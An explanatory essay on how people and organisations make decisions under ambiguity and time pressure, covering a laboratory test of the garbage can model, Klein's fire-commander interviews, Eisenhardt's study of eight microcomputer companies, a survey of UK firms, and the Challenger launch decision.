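
### Evidence from people and organisations

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated people with real ones. They put 64 people in Denmark and Italy into groups of four. Each group played ten times, facing eight choices and sixteen problems over ten periods each time. Any member could work on any choice, while the problems moved between choices according to the original rule. The screen showed how much effort each choice needed and how much it had received. Members had no conflict of interest, because everyone's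 chance of a prize depended on how many problems the group solved.

The groups made 62% of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60% when simulated people played the same game. They solved an average of 2.98 out of sixteen problems, compared with 2.64 in the simulation. Individuals varied much more than the model assumes. When they had more than one choice, they picked the one closest to completion 57% of the time and the one furthest from completion 34% of the time. They did not improve with practice. In interviews afterwards, members of unsuccessful groups said they had confused one another by trying to adapt.

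Knudsen and colleagues then simulated people who picked choices at random. They solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as people who always went for the choice closest to completion. The problems in this game were hard, and a group that always took the easiest choice completed choices that problems had just left, without solving them. Simulated groups also did better when more members went for the hardest choice. This suggests that a team of reviewers who all take whatever seems closest to being finished may get through many items while neglecting the difficult ones, although a laboratory game with four players is weak evidence about any particular team.

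The experiment supports the model's assumptions about how people behave in garbage can conditions. It cannot show how many organisations have those conditions, because Knudsen and colleagues built the moving problems and shifting choices into the game. They observe that researchers have used the verbal theory to interpret many field studies but have rarely tested the model against evidence. The original university studies don't test the model independently either, because the model came from them. March and Olsen later reported a larger project on ambiguity in a book listed by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, but that project also dealt with educational organisations.

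*The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* includes several cases from outside universities. One study followed an open-source software project through a full release cycle, during which 135 contributors dealt with 719 reported bugs. The project resembled an organised anarchy because participation was voluntary and nobody assigned work from above. Yet the links between contributors and bugs formed stable local patterns, which suggests that people sorted themselves among problems in a more orderly way than random encounters would produce.

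Another study used recordings of the advisers who met with President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Their attendance was stable and their goal, the removal of Soviet missiles, was clear, so two of the three conditions for an organised anarchy were missing. The third was present, because it was unclear how the available options would achieve the goal. According to the study, Kennedy could choose a blockade only because the group suppressed talk of its dangers, and the later decision not to intercept a Soviet tanker owed less to caution than to indecision that could not last. The case fits the verbal theory's account of ambiguity, but it provides little evidence about the simulation, where trouble comes mainly from the movement of people and problems.

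In architectural competitions, entrants submit designs and the organisers are supposed to pick the best. A detailed field study in the same collection found that the organisers chose the winner first and only afterwards established that its design was better than the others. The researchers did not consider this a fault, because the designs differed in so many ways that there was no common scale for comparing them, and the organisers had to rely on intuition and judgement.

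## Fast decisions by fire commanders and computer companies

Unlike a university committee, a fire commander usually cannot postpone a choice or wait for problems to move elsewhere. Two field studies from the 1980s examined people who had to decide quickly. In one, fire commanders acted within seconds and seldom considered more than one option. In the other, the executive teams at computer companies that decided fastest considered more options than the slow teams.

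### Interviews with fire commanders

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 American fire officers, conducted for a US Army research institute. The officers averaged 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. They described 32 demanding incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had known at each point, what else would have been possible and why the officer had acted that way.

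The researchers identified 156 decision points, which they defined as moments when the commander could have done something else. The commanders made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute, many of them in under 30 seconds. In 61% of cases, the researchers judged that the commander was about to lose control of the fire or that someone's life was in danger.

Klein and colleagues had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options. Even that turned out to be rare.

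| How the commander decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 114 |
| Remembered a particular past incident | 0 | 3 |
| Devised a new course of action | 4 | 7 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Commanders compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or just under 12%. Even then, they usually based the decision on a single consideration. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and used a ladder instead of what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

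The 12% depends on how the researchers counted. Commanders rarely felt that they had made a decision, and usually could not name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. If the researchers had counted only the choices commanders were aware of making, they would have found far fewer decision points, and a much higher share would have involved comparing options.

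### Recognition-primed decision

Klein and colleagues called the usual process recognition-primed decision. It works as follows:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, from its visible signs, its likely causes and the goals at stake. This brings to mind what should happen next and a short queue of actions, with the most typical one first.
2. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place.
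3. If it seems to work, the commander orders it. If it runs into a difficulty, the commander adjusts it. If no adjustment helps, the commander drops it and takes the next action in the queue.
4. The commander watches what happens and reassesses the situation if events don't match expectations.

One officer considered four ways to rescue a woman, one after another, in less than a minute. When he arrived at the highway overpass, she was semi-conscious and hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger everyone. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a strap, another standard device, but it had the same drawback. He tried to think of a different way to use the strap but found none simple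 enough to explain to his crew. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind.

The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope, but ropes had gone out of use as a main rescue tool and he had not thought of one. He was satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough. This can work quickly partly because experienced commanders recognise the situation and tend to think of a workable option first. But they may never discover that a better option exists.

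The fourth step probably saved a crew in another incident. An officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water didn't fit an ordinary house fire.

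The researchers interviewed the officers after the incidents, most of which were less than a year old. To avoid leading the officers towards the researchers' own conclusion, the interviewers looked first for signs that the officers had compared options, which the officers firmly denied. The researchers did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They studied how commanders decided but did not score whether the decisions were right. The study therefore cannot show that commanders who consider one option do better than those who compare several, and Klein and colleagues offered their model as a hypothesis.

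Later researchers relied less on memory. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) coded video of British incidents filmed from the participants' viewpoint, and used the footage to prompt the participants' recollections. They too found that decision-making departed markedly from the orderly models behind official guidance. According to FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, Cohen-Hatton and Honey also worked on training commanders to use a rapid mental checklist. The commander can still start from a single option, but before acting on it asks what it is meant to achieve, what will probably happen and whether the benefit justifies the risk.

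### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Klein spent much of his career studying successful expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They adopt Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a sign in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. Such knowledge can be reliable only under two conditions:

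- The environment must be regular. The signs that people can observe must have a stable relationship with what happens next.
- People must have had enough opportunity to learn these regularities, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and clear.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards follow stable odds, so players can learn which bets are favourable. Firefighting is also fairly regular, and its feedback is fast. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander in the 1988 study knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source. The smoke stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition, a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study in which experts forecast political events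 no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind develops only under conditions that can be specified.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. Expertise can also vary within one job. Auditors, for example, judge unpaid invoices well but are much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

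### A reviewer who seldom learns the outcome

A reviewer can work in a regular environment and still fail the second condition. Suppose that a reviewer examines 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and refuses 20 requests, of which ten are harmful and ten are harmless. The reviewer has blocked half of the harmful requests:

actual detection rate = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%

Ten harmful requests have got through. Suppose that only two of them cause damage that anyone traces back to the review. Nobody carries out the refused requests, so nobody discovers that ten of them were harmless. As far as the reviewer can tell, all 20 refusals were correct and there were two mistakes:

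apparent detection rate = 20 ÷ (20 + 2) = 91%

More practice will not correct this impression. A reviewer who handles many similar requests may become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a more extreme case, an early twentieth-century doctor with a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. Refusing a request is far less harmful, but it also removes the evidence that could prove the refusal wrong.

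A reviewer may be skilled at only some parts of the job. A programmer who reviews code can learn to spot a fault that automated tests expose within minutes, but has much less chance to learn the signs of a security flaw that someone discovers two years later.

Replacing the reviewer with a formula might help, but it would not solve the feedback problem. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63, the professionals in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. When the signs are weak, formulas have the advantage of consistency. But their designers need a measurable outcome and many similar cases, and an organisation that doesn't record what happened after each approval lacks the measurable outcome.

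Kahneman and Klein also recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously. Each member has two minutes to write down the reasons, and then everyone reads theirs out, starting with the leader. The exercise is meant to bring out doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan.

### Eight microcomputer companies

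*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer companies in 1984–85. IBM had recently entered the market, demand was growing at double-digit rates, and technology changed so quickly that information was often out of date. The companies, which the paper gives pseudonyms, had between 50 and 500 employees. Pairs of researchers interviewed all 53 members of the top management teams and asked about facts and events rather than opinions. They traced ten decisions and timed each from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

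| Company | Decision | Months taken | Options | How the team considered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | New strategy | 1.5 | 4 | Together |
| Triumph | New product | 1.5 | 2 | Together |
| Forefront | New product | 2 | 3 | Together |
| Zap | Alliance | 3 | 4 | Together |
| Promise | New strategy | 4 | 3 | Together |
| Omicron | Which new strategy | 6 | 2 | Together |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | Together |
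| Neutron | Alliance | 12 | 2 | One after another |
| Alpha | New product | 12 | 2 | One after another |
| Presidential | New product | 18 | 2 | One after another |

Eisenhardt found that the fast teams often used more information than the slow ones, although earlier researchers had generally assumed that people decide faster when they gather less. The fast teams' information was about the present. Zap's executives reviewed orders every day and engineering schedules every week, while Omicron's spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends. The four fast teams held an average of 2.5 regular meetings a week about current operations, and the four slow ones averaged one. Eisenhardt suggests that constant attention to current figures helped executives notice problems early and gave them practice in responding together. It may also have trained their intuition, much as a fire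 commander's intuition develops through years of fighting fires.

The fast teams also pursued several options at once. When Zap needed money, it negotiated with several possible partners while exploring bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with its second choice. Presidential explored only one product for nine months. When that plan collapsed, it had no alternative ready and spent another five months searching. Eisenhardt adds that comparing options reveals their weaknesses, and that people pursuing several options become less attached to any one. The fast teams saved time by analysing each option only briefly.

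The table does not fit this explanation perfectly, because considering options at the same time was not enough to make a team fast. Triumph chose its new product from two options considered together and took six weeks. Omicron also considered two options together, on two occasions, but took 12 months the first time and six months the second.

### Advice and disagreement

Eisenhardt found no link between how fast a company made decisions and how much power was concentrated in its chief executive. For example, Alpha's domineering chief executive worked on a new product largely alone for most of a year, and when he presented it, his whole team objected.

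All the fast companies used what Eisenhardt calls a two-tier advice process. The chief executive consulted the whole top team but relied most on one or two very experienced people, whom she calls counsellors. Zap's counsellors were 46 and 55 and had long careers in the industry. When Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on the team, he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow companies had no counsellor, and Omicron's two were 32 and 33. Eisenhardt thinks counsellors helped develop options quickly and gave the chief executive the confidence to choose. The chief executive could also speak openly to them, since many were old colleagues with little left to prove.

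Fire commanders relied on trusted colleagues too. They normally accepted a crew's report that a building had become too dangerous, without checking it themselves. At the plastics factory, however, a captain on the roof was working with a commander who did not know him well. The captain felt his warnings were not getting through, and had to climb down and repeat them in person.

The fast companies also shared a rule for ending disagreement, which an executive at Promise called "consensus with qualification". The team first tries to agree. If it can't, the chief executive hears everyone's views and then chooses, often with the head of the department most affected. At Forefront, some executives wanted a new product to answer a competitor, others feared it would take engineers away from a more innovative design, and a third group preferred to extend an existing product. They argued over several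 meetings, and then the chief executive chose. Some still disagreed, but most executives in the study seemed content to have been heard and did not want to make choices outside their own departments.

The slow companies tended to wait for an event to end the argument. Presidential insisted on full agreement, which in effect gave every executive a veto, and reached a decision only after several opponents had left the company. At Alpha, an approaching annual meeting prompted the chief executive to impose a new idea without consulting anyone. Outside deadlines can speed up a decision without improving the analysis, which is also a problem in drug approval.

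Mintzberg and colleagues had found that disagreements interrupted and delayed decisions, but Eisenhardt found no link between speed and the amount of conflict. The fast teams differed in having a way to stop arguing. Their rule lets people object but not block a decision indefinitely, which suits a choice between products. It would be less suitable for a safety review, where an objection may be meant to stop the project.

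### One option or several

The difference between the two studies is partly a matter of how long it takes to test an option. A commander can imagine an action in seconds, whereas a company may need months to find out whether a product is feasible or a partner is willing. Suppose that each option takes time *m* to check and has probability *p* of proving workable. Someone who checks options one at a time until one works will need, on average:

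expected time = *m* ÷ *p*

Evaluating options one at a time is fast for a fire commander but slow for a computer company, because the company needs much longer for each option. If half of all options are workable, a commander who needs ten seconds for each will find a workable one in 20 seconds on average. A company that needs six months for each will take a year on average, and can save much of that time by exploring several at once.

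Familiarity also matters. A commander who has seen hundreds of house fires can expect the first idea to be reasonable, so *p* is high. Few executives have chosen between an alliance and a public share offering often enough to rely on their first idea. Klein (2008) describes a similar theory by the psychologist Hammond, in which how much people rely on recognising patterns rather than on analysis depends on the time and information available.

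The pumping-station fire in the 1988 study supports this explanation. An oil tank had ruptured and ignited, and fire companies from six small towns took a week to contain the blaze. None of the local chiefs had seen anything like it. They compared options or devised new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. They argued for two days, set aside a third to plan, and eventually brought in consultants who had experience of such fires and saw immediately what to do. The chiefs had more time, less relevant experience and more people to consult than usual, so we cannot tell from this case which of these led them to deliberate more. Klein and colleagues suspected that the comparing had more to do with working as a group.

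The two studies also counted options differently. Klein and colleagues asked what one person had in mind just before acting. Eisenhardt counted every option that any executive mentioned over weeks or months. An individual executive at Zap might have considered only one option at a time, like a fire commander, while the team as a whole had four.

### What eight companies can show

Eisenhardt also found that the fast companies performed better. In the year after the study, Promise's sales grew 500% and Zap sold shares to the public, while Presidential's sales fell 30% and Neutron went bankrupt. Omicron recovered after replacing its chief executive with someone who, according to colleagues, made decisions faster. Eisenhardt calls the evidence for this link tenuous, because many other things affect a company's results. Zap and Forefront were already growing and profitable when she studied them,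 and success may have made deciding easier.

All four fast companies used current information, considered several options, consulted experienced counsellors and followed the same rule for disagreements. Eight companies are too few to separate the effects of these habits, and a company that adopted only one might gain nothing. Eisenhardt also developed her propositions from the same companies she used to check them.

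The interviews were retrospective, but each decision had several witnesses, which made errors easier to catch. Executives generally agreed about when a decision had begun and ended. But the beginning was defined as the first deliberate action, so a company that worried about a problem for a year before scheduling a meeting would have looked fast.

Two related studies add less support than they might appear to. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, concluded from four microcomputer companies that the successful ones decided quickly but carefully, and carried out bold strategies in small, safe steps. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, found that executives in eight companies formed secret alliances and withheld information more often when the chief executive held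 most of the power, and that such companies performed poorly. Six of the eight have the same pseudonyms as companies in the 1989 study, so the samples are not independent.

### Speed and quality in 117 UK firms

Some later studies linked fast decisions to growth and profit, while others found that new companies that decided quickly were less likely to survive. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) suspected that whether speed helped depended on a company's business environment. They surveyed two senior managers at each of 117 UK firms about one recent strategic decision. One manager rated how quickly the firm had made the decision and described the business environment. The other rated how good the decision had turned out to be, so that one person's general optimism could not produce a link between speed and quality.

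The researchers measured two features of the environment. The first was how unpredictably customers, competitors and products changed. The second was how much room the firm had to grow and to survive a mistake. Their statistical model allowed the effect of speed to depend on both:

effect of speed = *a* + *b* × change + *c* × room to grow + *d* × (change × room to grow)

Speed alone had almost no relationship with quality. In changing environments, faster decisions were better where there was plenty of room to grow (*t* = 4.02) and worse where conditions were hostile (*t* = −2.23). The *t* value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if there were no real relationship. In stable environments, the researchers found no clear relationship.

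Shepherd and colleagues explain that a firm with ample resources can correct a hasty decision, but a firm in a hostile market may not be able to. This fits Eisenhardt's results, because the companies she studied competed in a market that was growing fast as well as changing fast. Her advice may therefore not apply where change is rapid and mistakes are hard to reverse.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot establish that speed caused the difference in quality. The managers who rated the decisions had also helped to make them, and their average score was 5.7 out of 7. The "worse" decisions were therefore mostly ones that their makers liked somewhat less, and the sample may contain few real failures.

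## The decision to launch Challenger

The managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had one evening to settle a technical argument, and nobody could correct a mistake after liftoff. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published later that year, reproduces much of the testimony about how that advice changed.

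### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel. The rim of one cylinder fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed the connection. Connections made at the launch site were called field joints. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts, sealing it within a fraction of a second.

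Thiokol had predicted that the metal parts would bend towards each other under pressure, but in a 1977 test they bent apart. The gap therefore opened just when the rings had to seal it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, warned that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. They called for a design change in memos in 1978 and 1979, but the Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol disputed the measurements, and the two organisations still disagreed about them when Challenger flew.

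Marshall accepted in 1982 that the backup ring was unreliable and reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

Whether the backup ring would seal depended mostly on when it was needed. In August 1985, Thiokol estimated that it would seal if needed within the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but that its chances fell after that and were slight beyond 330 milliseconds. If the primary ring was slow to seal and then failed, the backup might no longer be able to seal.

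### Damage on earlier flights

The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Managers did not mention this at the top-level review for the next flight. When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted erosion on future flights based on that margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

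Two flights in 1985 were harder to explain. In January a shuttle made the coldest launch so far, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, one on each booster, and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but that the condition was acceptable. By the time Thiokol's 18-page briefing reached the top-level review, it had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Then, in April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint (a different joint on the booster) never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and then eroded the backup ring.

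Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal hold that required managers to deal with the problem before each flight, but he then waived it six times in a row. At Thiokol, the seal engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that without immediate action the company might lose a flight. Thiokol formed a task force, whose members soon complained that other departments were delaying them. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to clear old problems from the tracking system, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while the task force was still looking for a solution. The engineer who drafted that proposal told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." According to Mulloy, staff then recorded the problem as closed by mistake, so the hold never came up in Challenger's reviews.

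### Four levels of review

NASA's launch procedure followed the sequential model closely. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at the NASA centres reviewed the certificates at Level III, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed them at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. A management team then took responsibility for the final 48 hours and asked everyone to report new concerns.

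Everyone certified Challenger as ready on 15 January. The Commission went through several inches of paper from the readiness reviews and found no mention of O-ring problems. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the launch constraint or the waivers. Each level could examine only what the level below passed up, and Marshall no longer treated O-ring erosion as an anomaly because it was within the range seen on earlier flights. As damage became more common, it therefore became less likely to be reported to reviewers.

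### The evening of 27 January

High winds had forced NASA to postpone the launch until the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast in the early afternoon and became alarmed. In a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, they described their concerns to Marshall managers. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

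A larger call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings and thicken the grease around them, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He later compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he replied that he had no data to do so, but knew that the change was "away from goodness". Another participant objected that gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the 53°F flight had been much more extensive and much blacker. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

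Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his own recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy disagreed with the engineers' reading of the data and argued that the data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the joint. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. At some point Mulloy also asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Commission that people had taken this out of context. He said his point was that the joint had no temperature limit, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

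NASA had reason to question Thiokol's 53°F limit. It was the coldest temperature at which any shuttle had flown, not a calculated temperature at which a seal would fail. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who opposed the launch, could see why NASA questioned it. But he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. The motor was supposedly qualified only down to that temperature, and he doubted that all its parts met even that standard.

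Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about 30 minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive made the decision without polling the engineers. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts.

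At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and said that Thiokol now recommended launching. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Thiokol now argued that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup ring would seal if the primary did not. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call ended, and the NASA managers told him that they would pass on his concerns as advice.

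### What higher officials heard

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in high seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring concern was a Level III issue, that Level III had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the discussion had ended in favour of launching. Lucas did not tell Moore or Aldrich either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he said the reporting chain did not require it.

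Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known of them. The Commission thought NASA was highly unlikely to have gone ahead if the decision makers had known all the facts.

These statements came after seven people had died, and Lucas's testimony gives some reason to doubt them. He knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but he had also seen Kilminster's signed recommendation and regarded the matter as closed. Like many of the approvers Mintzberg and colleagues described, he received a finished answer. Aldrich might have reacted the same way to the same summary. The summary did not mention that Thiokol's engineers still disagreed, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known.

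### How the burden of proof moved

Before every earlier launch, Marshall had expected Thiokol to prove that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that on this occasion "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he recognised the change only several days later. Boisjoly had felt it during the call. The two rules can be written as follows:

usual rule: launch only if the evidence shows that the joint is safe

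rule that evening: postpone only if the evidence shows that the joint is unsafe

When the evidence is clear, the decision is the same whether engineers have to show that a launch is safe, which was the usual rule, or that it is unsafe. When the evidence is inconclusive, only the usual rule prevents a launch. Kilminster's admission that the data were inconclusive should therefore have been a reason to wait, but it became part of the case for launching.

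The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met this standard even though they were right. They could not have proved that all the field joints would fail, because five of the six held.

Asking for numbers favoured the case for launching, because most of the available numbers supported it. Mulloy could cite 24 flights and two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, although the test rig did not reproduce the joint. Thiokol had one striking measurement against launching, from a bench test in which engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so a 2.4-second loss of contact in this test did not mean that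 a joint would fail, and nobody knew how to turn the results into a probability.

Boisjoly faced ambiguity as much as uncertainty. He feared that cold would make the seal behave so differently that earlier flights would no longer be a guide. Asking for a probability assumes that people already know which evidence counts. Reviewers who insisted on a probability gave his concern no weight. Testers at OpenAI would face the same problem if they had doubts about an AI model but could not quantify them.

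NASA had also done little to produce the kind of number it wanted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argued that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quoted NASA's former head of reliability as saying "statistics don't count for anything".

### The flights without damage

The managers did discuss temperature that night, but they compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. This list shows no obvious pattern, and it explains why the flight at 75°F seemed such a good answer to Boisjoly. According to the statistics text *Examples and applications*, people left out the undamaged flights because they felt that these contributed no information about temperature. Putting them back changes the picture:

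| O-ring temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

The Rogers Commission gives the second row as three flights out of 20, but one of those flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven with damage is

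35 ÷ 8,855 ≈ 0.4%

This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature separating cold flights from warm ones was chosen after seeing the results. A change in leak testing could also explain the pattern. From February 1984, technicians tested field joints at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings, and all four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones.

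The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the probability of an event changes with a measurement. There were six primary field-joint rings on each of the 23 flights, 138 in all, and nine of them had damage. If *p* is the chance of damage to a ring at temperature *t* in °F, the fitted equation is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *t*

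| Temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number of damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage to a ring is much more common than a disaster, so the statisticians estimated the risk of catastrophic joint failure separately. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the data cannot confirm that the curve keeps its shape there. The joint that failed was probably even colder. Thiokol later calculated that it was at 16°F, partly because liquid hydrogen in the fuel tank had drawn heat out of it (U.S. House of Representatives, 1986).

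Surely no one on the call would have accepted a 13% risk of losing the crew. But if the true risk was near that estimate, the launch would probably have succeeded, so even this analysis would not have proved that the launch would fail, as Lund thought he had to.

### Could the engineers have known?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blamed the engineers for not presenting the risk in more convincing charts. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* claims that Tufte's own chart would have saved the astronauts. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) rejects Tufte's charge. The engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the soot on the 53°F flight and had not received them. They had told their managers that continuing to fly without an explanation could be catastrophic, and they recommended against launching at a temperature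 far below any in their records. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the testimony supports him on these points.

Records of damage and temperature existed, and the engineers could have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F with a simple count of all the flights. Their failure to produce one is understandable, since they had only about six hours between learning the forecast and presenting their charts. The Commission's criticism is stronger when applied to the preceding year, when both Thiokol and NASA had time for a careful analysis and neither did one.

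A better chart might not have stopped the launch. It would have had no data points below 53°F, so Mulloy could still have said that it proved nothing about 31°F. Lund was already persuaded, since he presented the recommendation to wait. He changed his position after Marshall challenged the recommendation and Mason asked him to think as a manager.

### Misconduct, pressure or normal practice

The Commission blamed a flawed process. In its view, Marshall tended to contain serious problems rather than report them upwards, and Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Others have stressed the launch schedule or accused managers of knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Mulloy's remark about April is consistent with schedule pressure, and Boisjoly believed his managers were under great pressure to launch. But Mason said Marshall's remarks made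 little difference to him.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record and turned her study of Challenger into a revisionist one. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) took about ten years. According to Psych Safety's summary, she found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. She called the process behind the decision the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

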